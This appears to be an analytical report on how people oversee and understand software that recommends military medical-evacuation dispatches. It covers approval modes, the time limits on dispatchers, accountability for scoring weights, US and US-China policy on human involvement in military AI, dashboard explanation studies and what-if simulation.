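A planning tool can present the same recommendation to a person in several ways. In the one-helicopter example, with a 10 percent chance of an urgent request, holding the helicopter scored 1.6 and sending it to the priority patient scored 1.4.

**The tool recommends and a person approves.** The screen shows "hold", and the dispatcher accepts or refuses. This arrangement is quick and is the closest to what Jenkins and colleagues propose. The dispatcher need not form a plan before seeing the machine's, which saves effort but may mean that nobody checks the recommendation independently.

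**The tool offers several options.** The screen shows "hold, 1.6" and "send, 1.4", and the dispatcher has to pick. The small gap is useful information, because a doubt about the urgency label could easily outweigh 0.2 points. With only two possible actions, the dispatcher sees them all. When the task is to station vehicles, the software has to select a few plans to show the planner, and three nearly identical layouts would leave the planner little choice.

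**The person makes a plan and the tool criticises it.** The dispatcher decides to send the helicopter, and the screen then shows that this would leave none for an urgent request that has a 10 percent chance of arriving, an expected loss of 0.2 points. The person keeps practising the whole task and brings in outside knowledge from the start. But this arrangement takes longer, and people may never think of the best plan when there are very many options. The criticism also covers only what the model contains, so a bad plan can pass without comment. A later section covers experiments comparing this arrangement with direct recommendation.

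**A commander approves a policy in advance and the machine applies it.** For example, the commander accepts the rule "hold whenever the chance of an urgent request is above 6.7 percent", and nobody decides again when the priority patient's request comes in. This is the fastest arrangement. Deciding in advance gives the commander more time to think but less information about the patient.

A staff can combine these approaches. Criticism seems to suit planners, who have an afternoon to work, while a dispatcher is more likely to need either one recommendation or two scored options.

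American air traffic management has tried several arrangements of this kind between people. Before 1992, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) mostly told airlines which routes to fly. From 1992, an airline could request a different route, and a specialist at the FAA's command centre consulted traffic managers along the route before approving or refusing it. Smith and colleagues report that one airline made about 15,000 requests in a year and that the FAA approved 75 percent of them, which saved a large amount of fuel. Each decision drew on the airline's knowledge of its own costs and the FAA's knowledge of congestion. But the arrangement needed extra staff, and the airlines found the FAA too cautious at times.

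### The Hawaii exercise

Most studies of evacuation dispatching end with a simulation, but Al-Husseini, Wray and Kochenderfer also used their software to time the flights of two Army helicopters off Oahu on October 11, 2023 (*Semi-Markovian Planning to Coordinate Aerial and Maritime Medical Evacuation Platforms*). One helicopter lowered a manikin onto a moving Army ship, and the other collected it and flew it to a hospital.

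The model is a variant of the Markov decision process in which the time between decisions varies and affects the score. For each transfer, the software can choose one of three ships, an airfield, or a direct flight to the hospital. It simulates possible sequences of later requests and adds up the results, using most of its computation on the actions that look promising, rather than looking up a finished policy. In simulated fighting across two islands, the best policy that used ships outperformed the best policy without them by 35 percent.

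In the exercise, the pickup site and the hospital were both on Oahu and both helicopters took off from the same airfield, so the detour by sea was there to demonstrate the transfer. The exercise could test only the timing. If the second helicopter arrives early, it burns fuel while circling, and if it arrives late, the patient waits on deck.

People and software divided the work as follows:

1. The software received the number of patients, the characteristics of the helicopters and the ship, and live updates on positions and traffic delays.
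2. The solver worked out when each helicopter should take off.
3. Command posts at the airfield and on the ship received a checklist with those times.
4. Aircrews, who had trained for months, flew the helicopters and hoisted the manikin.
5. Maritime traffic held up the first helicopter, and the system automatically put back the second launch to match.

The journey from request to hospital took 76 minutes, 16 of them due to the traffic. The second helicopter reached the ship three minutes after the first had left. If the system delayed it by the full 16 minutes, it would otherwise have arrived about 13 minutes before the first one left.

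Al-Husseini and colleagues do not report who could refuse the launch times or whether anyone confirmed the new one. The checklist may have been an instruction or a recommendation that an officer approved. The automatic delay looks more like a policy, approved in advance, of keeping the two flights synchronized. Automating it was sensible because the goal had not changed, the correction was simple arithmetic, and the helicopter was still on the ground, where a person could easily reverse the decision.

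In a battle, a 16-minute delay might mean that another casualty needs the second helicopter more, or that the first helicopter would do better to fly straight to the hospital. Keeping the flights coordinated would then be the wrong aim, and a person should decide what to do. A designer could let the software adjust launch times by up to, say, 20 minutes while no other request is waiting, and otherwise require the dispatcher to decide. Al-Husseini and colleagues similarly conclude that the updating system must assess risk before it changes existing guidance. They also warn that their model relies on regular reports from every aircraft and ship, and that planners need a fallback for when communication fails.

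### Forty requests in ten minutes

Suppose an attack produces 40 requests within ten minutes and one dispatcher must approve a recommendation for each. That leaves 15 seconds per request. If a proper check, with a question over the radio and a look at the alternatives, takes two minutes, the dispatcher can check five recommendations and has to accept or refuse the other 35 without examining them.

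If four of the forty recommendations are wrong for reasons the dispatcher could discover only by radio, checking five at random would find an average of 0.5 errors. Checking all forty would take 80 minutes, so the one-hour standard for the last patient would run out before any vehicle set off.

This dispatcher has authority over all forty decisions but time for only five. By the definition above, the dispatcher is in the loop for those five and only formally signs off on the other 35. Accepting a bad recommendation among the 35 is not overreliance, because the dispatcher had no way to recognise that it was wrong.

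More staff would help up to a point. Eight dispatchers could check all forty requests in ten minutes, but they would be assigning the same few helicopters, so each would have to know what the others were doing. Smith and colleagues describe this weakness in air traffic management, where splitting a task keeps each person's share manageable but relies on people noticing when they need to talk. One airline they describe sent 15,000 route requests a year, or about 42 a day, and needed extra staff even at that pace.

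The machine could also handle the clear cases and pass the doubtful ones to the dispatcher, though it is difficult to tell which are doubtful. Software can flag a request when the best two actions have nearly equal scores, but a wrong urgency label can make the gap between the scores misleadingly large. Some flags would have to come from people, such as a medic who adds "category uncertain" to the request.

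### A policy approved in advance

When dispatches follow a policy approved in advance, nobody is in the loop for individual dispatches, because each can go ahead without a human decision. The commander can still be in the loop for the choice of policy. Authority and time are easy to provide there, since the commander can refuse the policy and can take days to consider it.

Understanding the consequences is much harder, because refusals of urgent patients can go unnoticed among thousands of entries. To put the commander in the loop, the staff would need to pick out the refusals, the longest expected waits and the regions that lose cover, and get a decision on each.

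A commander's approval of a policy also gets out of date, because the best action in a quiet period may not be the best when requests become more frequent. The order should therefore state the conditions under which the policy lapses, such as a rate of requests, a shortage of escorts or the loss of a hospital, and name the person who then takes over.

The FAA ran into both problems when it loosened its rules again in 1995. Airlines could file the routes they preferred, within limits, without asking for approval. Traffic managers watched for severe weather and suspended the programme in parts of the country when necessary, which worked as a lapse condition. But the airlines' flight dispatchers had to allow for congestion without the data to predict it. One told Smith and colleagues that it was "like shooting ducks in the dark". Another complained that there was no feedback, so nobody was getting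 any smarter. A commander who approves a dispatching policy and never hears what happened to the patients it delayed would be in the same position.

### Who answers for the result

Suppose the tool recommends holding the helicopter, the dispatcher agrees, and the priority patient dies on the road. Responsibility depends on what went wrong. If the medic had reported that the patient was getting worse and the dispatcher ignored the report, the dispatcher made the mistake. If the forecast put the chance of an urgent request at 10 percent when it was really 2 percent, the forecast was at fault, and so were the people who accepted it for use. If the dispatcher had only 15 seconds to decide, the commander who arranged the work that way is more responsible than the dispatcher. If every input was right, the death may have resulted from a risk that the commander accepted by approving the weights.

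A dispatcher can reasonably answer for a recommendation only to the extent that the four conditions held. Otherwise the dispatcher takes the blame for a decision that somebody else made in practice. The incentives also favor following the tool, because after a bad outcome a dispatcher who followed it can point to the screen, while one who overrode it has to explain a record showing that the software advised otherwise. To judge either dispatcher fairly, investigators need a log of what the screen showed, how much time there was and what the dispatcher knew from other sources, for both accepted and refused recommendations.

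Responsibility for the weights is easier to lose sight of, because they sit inside a formula. In the model behind the Hawaii exercise, the score for moving a patient between facilities after t minutes is the larger of two numbers:

score = max( e^(−(t/125)⁷), 1 − 0.0042t )

The first number estimates the chance of survival. The second falls linearly with time and represents the military benefit of clearing casualties from the battlefield so that ground forces can move. At 90 minutes the survival estimate is about 0.90 and sets the score. At 150 minutes the estimate is only about 0.03, but the score is 0.37 because the second number is now higher. After about two hours, a transfer's score therefore comes mainly from its benefit to troop movement.

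That priority may be defensible in a large war, and Al-Husseini and colleagues state it openly and say users can adjust it. But it is a commander's judgement, with medical consequences, and an analyst should not have to make it alone by choosing 0.0042. A signed statement of the weights, in words as well as numbers, would show who made the choice, and dispatchers would not have to defend a priority they did not set.

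### What American rules require

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the best-known American rule on military autonomy, but it hardly applies to evacuation planning. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. According to Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, commanders and operators who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Software that assigns unarmed ambulances is not a weapon system, so the directive does not give a dispatcher the right to refuse a recommendation or a minimum time to consider one, and it does not require a dashboard.

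A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 (NSPM-11) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Secretary of Defense in a letter what would offset the risks of any revision that limited human judgement over the use of force (Gallego (2026)). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on September 3, but no new version appears to be public, so the January 2023 text is still the latest available.

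A new version could cover some planning tools. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That could include software that helps staff choose targets. Such software is already common. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University, says American commands now broadly use the Maven Smart System, which combines data into a shared picture and supports targeting decisions. An evacuation tool would still fall outside the definition.

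The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, are broader and cover every kind of AI. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel must exercise appropriate judgement and care and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI. "Governable" means that they must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An evacuation tool should meet both standards, but neither requires a person to approve each dispatch, and "appropriate" doesn't specify how much time or information that person should have. It is unclear how much weight the principles carry since the 2026 memorandum.

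According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 makes commanders at every level personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. The summary includes no similar duty for AI recommendations that a commander follows.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and neither side should launch a major military operation without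 a human being involved.

These versions differ in scope, since only the first would cover the dispatch of a single ambulance. None of them defines involvement, so an officer who signs off forty recommendations in ten minutes would count as involved in all forty. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

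Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden had reached a narrower but stricter understanding in 2024, when they agreed that humans would always make the final decision on using nuclear weapons, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026).

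## What makes a planning dashboard understandable

Jenkins, Lunday and Robbins want a readily understood dashboard, so that a dispatcher can judge a recommendation by its consequences. Most designers would call their own screen understandable, so the word needs a test. One option is to let a dispatcher use the screen for as long as the job allows and then ask three questions:

1. What does the tool recommend?
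2. Why is that better than the next best action?
3. What would have to change for another action to be better?

In the example with one free helicopter, a dispatcher passes by saying that the tool recommends holding it because a 10 percent chance of an urgent request outweighs a slower journey for the priority patient. Sending it would be better if that chance fell below about 6.7 percent, or if the patient were more badly hurt than the label suggests. The third question is the hardest to bluff, because an examiner can change one input, such as the forecast, and ask the dispatcher to predict the new recommendation.

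A screen can be easy to use and still fail this test. If it shows only the word "hold" and a large button, a dispatcher can use it without training but can answer only the first question. Feeling that you understand a plan is also a poor guide to whether you do. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, asked people whether a robot's plan suited a given set of priorities. People were right less often when the plan did not suit the priorities, but they were just as confident.

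### What the screen has to show

To answer the three questions, the dispatcher needs the situation and the age of the data, the recommendation, the runner-up and the gap between them, the uncertainty, and the main assumptions. For the one-helicopter example, an invented screen might look like this:

| Part of the screen | What the dispatcher sees |
|---|---|
| Situation | One priority patient, request 4 minutes old. One helicopter free, position 1 minute old. One ground ambulance free, position 6 minutes old. Forecast of urgent requests 5 hours old. |
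| Recommendation | Hold the helicopter and send the ground ambulance (score 1.6) |
| Runner-up | Send the helicopter (score 1.4) |
| Uncertainty | Chance of an urgent request while the helicopter is away: 10 percent, plausibly 5 to 15 |
| What would reverse it | A chance below 6.7 percent, or a patient who is really urgent |
| Assumptions | The road is open, the medic's category is right, and the helicopter is fit to fly |

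A dashboard needs to show the age of each item separately because some go stale much faster than others. A helicopter flying at 240 kilometres an hour moves four kilometres in a minute. A forecast can stay useful for longer, but one made five hours ago may predate the battle.

A gap of 0.2 points means little to anyone who did not write the formula. It would help to add that this is half of what the priority patient loses by travelling by road.

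The range around the forecast matters because the recommendation changes within it. If the true chance is 5 percent, sending the helicopter is better by 0.1 points, but if it is 15 percent, holding is better by 0.5 points. Showing only "10 percent" would hide this.

The screen should show only the assumptions that the dispatcher can check or that could plausibly fail that night. The model's many other assumptions, such as hospitals never filling up, belong in a briefing before the operation.

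### Short rules in place of a long table

The exact policy for two helicopters in the 2018 model has 58,320 entries. An analyst can make such a policy readable by approximating it with a threshold or a small decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To build the tree, the analyst uses software to find the few questions that most closely reproduce the best action in every state. States that come up often, or in which a mistake has serious consequences, should count for more. The analyst then runs the tree and the full policy in the same model to measure how much the simplification lowers the score.

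The loss from simplifying the tree depends on what it leaves out. If a staff rounds the 6.7 percent threshold up to 10 percent to make it easier to remember, dispatchers will wrongly send the helicopter whenever the chance lies between the two figures, but each mistake loses less than 0.2 points. Dropping a whole question can do more harm. In the 2018 model, the right response to one kind of request from Kandahar depends on which province the busy helicopter is working in. A tree without that question leads to the same response in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

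The closest-available policy is a very short rule. In the 2018 model, it performed slightly worse than the optimiser in easy conditions and much worse under strain, when a staff most needs the optimiser.

The staff also has to decide whether the tree makes the recommendations or only explains those of the full policy. A tree that makes the recommendations scores lower than the full policy, but its explanations are always true. If the tree only explains, the score does not drop, but the explanation is sometimes false and the dispatcher cannot tell when. For dispatchers, letting the tree make the recommendations seems better unless the loss in score is large.

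### Why not the nearest helicopter?

People who look at a plan mostly want to know why it contains one thing and not another. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. About 90 percent were contrastive, with the form "why A rather than B?" In 75 of them, people wanted to know why an action was in the plan at all. In another 35, they wanted to know why the planner had chosen one action over another. A dispatcher, for example, might ask "why this helicopter and not the nearest?"

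Krarup and colleagues built software that answers by making a second plan:

1. The user picks a type of question and fills in the action it concerns.
2. The software turns the question into a constraint, for example that the plan must use the other action.
3. The original planner solves the problem again under that constraint.
4. The software checks the new plan against the original model and shows both plans side by side, with their costs and differences.

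In one example, two robots called Tom and Jerry work in a warehouse. Tom prepares a shelf eight minutes into the plan, long before Jerry brings the pallet that goes on it. A user asks why Tom does not prepare the shelf at least eight minutes later. In the second plan Tom waits, but then gets in Jerry's way, which delays the delivery by 7.5 minutes.

For a single dispatch, the software can show the comparison immediately, because the optimiser has already scored every option, including the nearest helicopter. But the dispatcher also needs to know why the scores differ. For example, the second-nearest helicopter might deliver the patient 14 minutes later but leave the nearest one free for an urgent request.

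A planner who asks the same kind of question about a layout of bases has to wait for a new solution. When Krarup and colleagues tried 840 computer-generated questions on standard planning problems, the typical extra wait was under four seconds. In 86 cases, however, the planning software found no solution within the time limit of three to six minutes.

Some of the forced plans were better than the originals. In one hard problem, the forced plan was about a third shorter, even though the question was random. A forced plan cannot beat an exact policy when the two are compared within the model, but it can beat an approximate one. A dispatcher who asks "why not the nearest?" may therefore find a mistake by the optimiser.

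The evidence that such answers help people is thin. In a second study, 20 volunteers used the software to understand the warehouse plan. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the two plans side by side. The first group's median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, and the second group's was 3. Both groups could ask contrastive questions, so the study tested the highlighting, not the questions. It also measured how well people felt they understood the plan, but didn't check whether they did. The volunteers spent more than 20 minutes on average with a single plan, which would be acceptable for a planner but too slow for a dispatcher.

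### Stating the trade-off

A policy can also be explained by what it gives up. The planner that Sukkerd and colleagues studied minimises a weighted sum of costs:

C(s, a) = Σ kᵢ · QAᵢ(s, a)

Here QAᵢ is the expected amount of one concern, such as travel time or collisions, from taking action a in state s, and kᵢ is the weight on that concern. For each concern, the software looks for another policy that does noticeably better on it while keeping the others low. It then fills in a template with the gain, the loss and the judgement that the gain is not worth the loss. For example, the robot could take a route five minutes shorter, but the expected number of collisions would rise by 0.4. If no policy does better on a concern, the software reports that the plan is already the best possible in that respect.

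For the helicopter, such a statement might read, "Sending it now would deliver this patient 30 minutes sooner, with a 10 percent chance of making an urgent patient wait an extra hour." A commander can disagree with that sentence much more easily than with a score of 1.6. Concerns without a natural unit need more care. Sukkerd and colleagues describe a route's intrusiveness by counting the places where the robot would disturb people, since a total penalty score would mean nothing to the user. A dashboard could likewise show danger to aircrews as the number of flights to sites with enemy troops nearby.

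Their experiment came closer to a test of understanding. They gave 106 people recruited online a list of prices for travel time, collisions and intrusiveness. Each person judged whether three delivery routes proposed by a robot were each the best available at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with priorities that didn't match the prices. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw one to three alternatives with the trade-offs explained. After the researchers excluded seven people for invalid answers, 50 remained in this group and 49 in the other.

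The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The odds are the number of correct answers for each incorrect one. The article also describes the result as people being "3.8 times more likely to be correct", which is wrong, because odds and probabilities are different things. Converting the coefficients into probabilities for a typical person and question gives:

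| | Robot's plan fits the priorities | Robot's plan does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% correct | 44% correct |
| With explanations | 89% correct | 75% correct |

When the plan did not fit and there was no explanation, people did worse than chance. Yet the mismatch barely affected their confidence, which averaged about 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is the dangerous case for a dispatcher, because the tool is optimising for something the commander does not want while everything on the screen looks normal. Explanations helped most here, though people were still wrong about one time in four.

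The participants could use a calculator to price the alternatives, so the improvement may have come from having another plan to compare rather than from the wording. If so, that is a good reason to show the second-ranked plan and its consequences on the screen. The participants also had exact prices, which commanders rarely have, and no casualty was waiting for their decision. Some explanations have made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, as a later section describes.

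### Models that managers will use

Operations researchers had this problem long before machine learning. John Little, a management scientist at MIT, complained in 1970 that managers "practically never" used the models built for them. His article, *Models and Managers*, set out six requirements for a model that a manager would use:

- Simple: it is easy to understand.
- Robust: it is hard to get absurd answers from it.
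- Easy to control: the manager knows which inputs would produce a desired output.
- Adaptive: people can adjust it as new information arrives.
- Complete: it includes the important phenomena, even if someone has to estimate their effects by judgement.
- Easy to communicate with: the manager can quickly change the inputs and understand the results.

The evacuation models fall short of these requirements in some ways. A policy that refuses an urgent patient because of a penalty for queueing is not robust. A model that leaves out the shortage of escorts is incomplete, and by Little's standard, including an officer's rough estimate of it would be better than omitting it. Completeness conflicts with simplicity, and Little (2004) explains in *Comments on "Models and Managers"* that the aim was to cover the important issues and leave out the rest.

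Ease of control also has a drawback, because a planner who knows which input produces the desired answer can keep adjusting it until the tool's output favors the plan the staff has already chosen. A record of the changes would at least let a commander notice this.

Little also quotes Marshall Fisher, who had built scheduling and inventory models for companies. Fisher found that complex models worked well as black boxes if they ran automatically after a period of validation. When a manager had to approve the results, simple and transparent models did better "every time". Most of Fisher's failures came from giving managers sophisticated models whose recommendations they did not understand and so would not carry out. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a policy that scores 2 percent better on paper could do worse in practice if dispatchers keep refusing it.

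### An American and a Polish system

The US military's patient-movement system, TRAC2ES, plans flights between hospitals and finds beds for the patients, but it does not send helicopters to the battlefield. During the Gulf War, before TRAC2ES, 60 percent of the patients US Transportation Command airlifted went to a different hospital from the one planned, according to Route Fifty's *DOD administers system cure*. The TRAC2ES scheduler could look two to five days ahead and allow for how many landings a patient could tolerate and how much rest they needed between flights.

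Its screen displayed overall totals next to individual planned and unplanned events, with urgent patients as large red squares. This helps users see the situation, but Route Fifty does not mention whether the screen also showed a runner-up or a reason for the chosen schedule. DOT&E's *TRANSCOM Regulating and Command & Control Evacuation System (TRAC2ES)*, a fiscal 1998 report by the Pentagon's testing office, describes plans for operational tests. Air Force testers were drawing up the test requirements with user representatives. The report came too early to include results, and neither account shows whether schedulers understood the recommendations.

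The Polish system uses sensors to measure each soldier's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Software converts the readings into a colour that shows the soldier's evacuation priority. Medical staff see the colours on a map, along with alerts for red cases and a quality rating for each reading. The system ranks casualties but does not choose vehicles, and medical staff make the final decision.

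*Decision Support System Proposal for Medical Evacuations in Military Operations* (Lubkowski, Krygier and colleagues, 2023) describes the laboratory version, in which each colour also has a reliability score. The score falls from 100 to 90 percent if the blood-oxygen sensor drops out, and to 50 percent if only the heart rate remains. An evacuation planning tool could usefully copy this, for instance by giving a lower score to a recommendation that relies on an old forecast.

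Other parts of the display could mislead. The version field-tested in *Smart Medical Evacuation Support System for the Military* (Krygier, Lubkowski and colleagues, 2024) shows a "chance of survival". For yellow and red cases this score measures how far the readings are from set limits, and for green cases it is always 100 percent, so it is not a probability. One soldier in the field test with a recorded breathing rate of zero was rated green, with a 100 percent chance of survival. The volunteers were healthy, so the sensor had presumably failed. Another soldier with a breathing rate of zero was rated yellow with a score of 25 percent, although yellow is supposed to mean more than 50. Blue can mean that the heart has stopped or that the measurements are poor.

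Operators would also find it hard to answer the third question in the test. Krygier and colleagues publish the normal range for each reading but keep the critical limits secret to protect intellectual property. Unless operators receive those limits separately, they cannot tell how close a yellow case is to turning red.

The field test checked the equipment, the radio links and the software while 30 soldiers wearing the sensors marched, ran and crawled. Rescuers had judged the signals from the laboratory version very useful, but neither article reports a test of whether operators understood the display or made better decisions with it.

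### Whether more data makes decisions worse

If a dashboard shows all this, a dispatcher with 15 seconds per request does not have time to read it, and unimportant details may hide the one that matters. Little describes a similar problem in marketing. In 1970 a manager could leaf through a standard report of 50 to 100 pages and spot the important changes, but this became impossible once the amount of data had grown about a thousandfold.

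Decision aids can do harm. Little cites two sets of laboratory experiments by Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1981) in which people who used a model based on judgemental estimates made worse decisions on average. However, two field experiments and another laboratory study found that such models improved decisions. All of these studies tested the use of a model rather than the amount of data on a screen, so they support the objection only indirectly.

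In the robot experiment, by contrast, the group that saw more information got more answers right. But the extra information was a few alternatives directly relevant to the question. Whether an item could change the decision probably matters more than how many items there are.

William Elm, whose company designed the TRAC2ES screen, told Route Fifty that when details are hidden behind menus, users have to remember what they were looking for and click too many times to find it. *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, by Smith, Layton and McCoy, suggests other ways to manage detail in airline flight planning: compact displays, alarms that draw attention to critical data, and a computer that handles the lower-level details unless the pilot chooses to work on them. These were ideas for a test system, not findings.

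A dispatcher's main screen could therefore show just the recommendation, the runner-up and the likeliest reason to reverse the choice, with a warning if any important data are old. A planner who has an afternoon can use the remaining detail. A staff can check whether the main screen shows the right amount by giving dispatchers a more detailed and a less detailed version under a realistic time limit and asking the three questions after each. If dispatchers answer worse with the more detailed version, that version shows too much.

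## What-if analysis: testing another policy before using it

A dispatcher or planner who understands a recommendation but still doubts it can test an alternative in the model before trying it on patients. In a what-if analysis, the user changes one part of the calculation, reruns it, and compares the predicted results. Jenkins and colleagues suggest varying both policies and weights, but changing a weight also changes what counts as a good result.

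### Four things a user can change

In the one-helicopter example, holding the helicopter beats sending it by 1.6 points to 1.4 when the chance of an urgent request is 10 percent. A user could ask four kinds of question about it:

| What the user changes | Question | Answer in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One action | What if the dispatcher sends the helicopter this time? | The expected score falls from 1.6 to 1.4 |
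| The policy | What if dispatchers always send it? | Over equal numbers of quiet and busy periods, the average score falls from 1.59 to 1.34 |
| An assumption about the world | What if the road is closed? | Sending wins by 1.4 to 1.0 |
| The weights of the goal | What if a priority patient counts double? | Sending wins by 2.4 to 2.2 |

Comparing policies requires testing them in more than one situation. The table uses an assumed chance of an urgent request of 2 percent in quiet periods and 15 percent in busy ones. Always sending the helicopter scores 1.08 in quiet periods and 1.6 in busy ones. Holding it whenever the chance is above 6.7 percent also scores 1.08 in quiet periods but scores 2.1 in busy ones. A user who tested only a busy night would see a gain of 0.5 points from holding the helicopter and could easily expect that gain every night.

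Closing the road cuts the score for ground evacuation from 0.6 to 0, so the priority patient gets nothing if the dispatcher holds the helicopter. The threshold for holding therefore rises from 6.7 to 16.7 percent. A dispatcher who had memorised the old threshold and kept using it would make the wrong choice all night.

The same change can sometimes reflect either a fact or a value judgment. Suppose the user raises the score for reaching an urgent patient late from 4 to 8. Sending now then scores higher, 1.8 to 1.6, and the threshold becomes 20 percent. Medics at the scene might have blood to transfuse, so that waiting does less harm. A medical officer can check that. Or the commander might have decided to tolerate longer waits, which only the commander has the authority to do. The dashboard should record which reason the user had.

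The thesis behind the evacuation model of Keneally and colleagues raises a similar question about response time. The military measures it until the patient arrives at a treatment facility. If helicopter crews can give transfusions, it may make more sense to measure the time to reach the patient, and the closest-available policy may perform well by that measure.

What-if analysis overlaps with forecasting, sensitivity analysis and explanation. Forecasting estimates what is likely to happen, such as the 10 percent chance of an urgent request, while what-if analysis compares the results of different choices given that forecast. Sensitivity analysis is in effect a long series of what-if questions that vary an input over a whole range to find out how much the result depends on it. Analysts often run it before a tool goes into service. Explanation can use the same calculation as what-if analysis,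 but someone who asks Krarup and colleagues' software for a second plan wants to understand the first and may not intend to adopt the second.

In a wargame, people make the decisions as events unfold, and an opponent may respond to them. The Government of Canada's *Medical Wargames* describes Lifeline Latvia, a game about medical care for a battle group in intense fighting. Experts commanded the key medical posts and could decide freely. They played it twice, on consecutive days in March 2025, with a different scenario each time. Comparing the average results of two policies takes many simulated runs, and two games are far too few. But a player can do something no programmer anticipated, so a staff could use a game to find questions worth simulating.

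### Running two policies on the same casualties

For a small model, software can calculate the value of each policy exactly. For a large one it has to simulate, as follows:

1. Generate a casualty stream, which is a list of requests for one imaginary operation with their times, places and urgency. Include everything else that depends on chance, such as the weather.
2. Run the first policy on this stream and record its score.
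3. Run the second policy on the same stream and record its score.
4. Subtract the first score from the second.
5. Repeat with new streams and average the differences.
6. Calculate an interval around the average to show how far chance could have moved it.

Five runs might produce these invented scores:

| Stream | Closest-available policy | Policy that reserves helicopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
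| 1 | 42 | 45 | +3 |
| 2 | 61 | 63 | +2 |
| 3 | 35 | 36 | +1 |
| 4 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| 5 | 48 | 47 | −1 |
| Average | 48.2 | 50.2 | +2 |

The scores vary a lot from stream to stream because some operations produce many more casualties than others. The differences between the two policies' scores vary much less because both policies face the same casualties in each stream. Even so, five runs are too few to show which policy is better. The 95 percent interval for the difference is about −0.8 to 4.8, so the reserving policy could still be slightly worse.

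The benefit of shared streams follows from the formula for the variance of a difference, where σ is the standard deviation of each policy's score and ρ is the correlation between them:

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

If the two policies' results each have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 180 = 20. If each policy gets its own random-number streams, the correlation is zero and the variance is 200. With many runs, the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 × √(variance / runs) on each side of the average difference. Narrowing it to ±1 therefore takes about 77 runs of each policy on shared streams and about 769 on separate ones. At one second per run, the planner waits less than three minutes with shared streams and more than 25 with separate ones.

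This works only if the software keeps the two runs matched. If it draws a random loading time whenever a helicopter lands, the match breaks once the policies dispatch different helicopters, because the landings happen in a different order and each patient gets a different loading time in each run. The programmer can avoid this by fixing each patient's loading time when generating the stream.

An average can also hide the worst outcomes. In *Sympathetic Decisions*, Drury, Klein and colleagues (2013) give an example of three emergency responses with the same average cost. One has the lowest best-case cost and the highest worst-case cost, and a manager who most fears a disaster might choose an option with a narrower range. The researchers' software runs tens to thousands of what-if cases for each option, varying conditions the manager cannot control, and plots each result as a dot.

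They plot dots because people tend to understand counts better than probabilities. They cite an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer in which doctors correctly interpreted a diagnostic test result more than four times as often when they received the figures as counts of cases. A dispatcher might find "an urgent request followed on 10 of 100 such nights" easier to use than "p = 0.1".

### Using weights to trace a trade-off

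A commander who has to choose weights can start by looking at what each weight would lead to. Suppose that 100 requests for priority patients arrive while one helicopter is free. Twenty of them come when the chance of an urgent request is 2 percent, and another twenty each at 6, 10, 14 and 18 percent. Multiplying both of the priority patient's scores by a weight changes the threshold for holding the helicopter, and so changes who waits:

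| Weight on priority patients | Hold when the chance is above | Priority patients sent by road | Urgent patients who wait, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.7% | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 80 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 60 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 40 | 3.6 |
| 2.5 | 16.7% | 20 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 10 |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a trade-off curve. Sending 20 priority patients by road instead of none saves 3.6 urgent patients from waiting, but sending all 100 instead of 80 saves only 0.4. A commander can choose a row based on the patients affected and let the analyst find the weight that produces it.

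The table also shows why adjusting weights can be frustrating. Any weight between 0.9 and 1.5 gives the same result as a weight of 1, so the commander could move a slider a long way without any effect, then cause a large change by moving it slightly further. In research on scheduling unmanned aircraft, Hanson and colleagues observed that operators thought more about overall goals than about numerical optimisation. Such operators would probably find the patient counts easier to work with than the slider.

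Weights can also miss good compromises. Suppose one helicopter layout covers 90 percent of demand with ten relocations, a second covers 78 percent with five, and a third covers 70 percent with none. If the score is coverage minus a penalty for each relocation, the second layout never scores highest. The first does when the penalty is below 2 points, and the third does when it is above 2. But a commander who can manage only five relocations would want the second.

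Jenkins avoided this problem in the planning model for southern Azerbaijan by limiting the numbers of staging sites and relocations instead of weighting them (the ε-constraint method). A commander can also interpret a limit of five relocations, unlike a penalty of 2 points.

### What an escort rule costs

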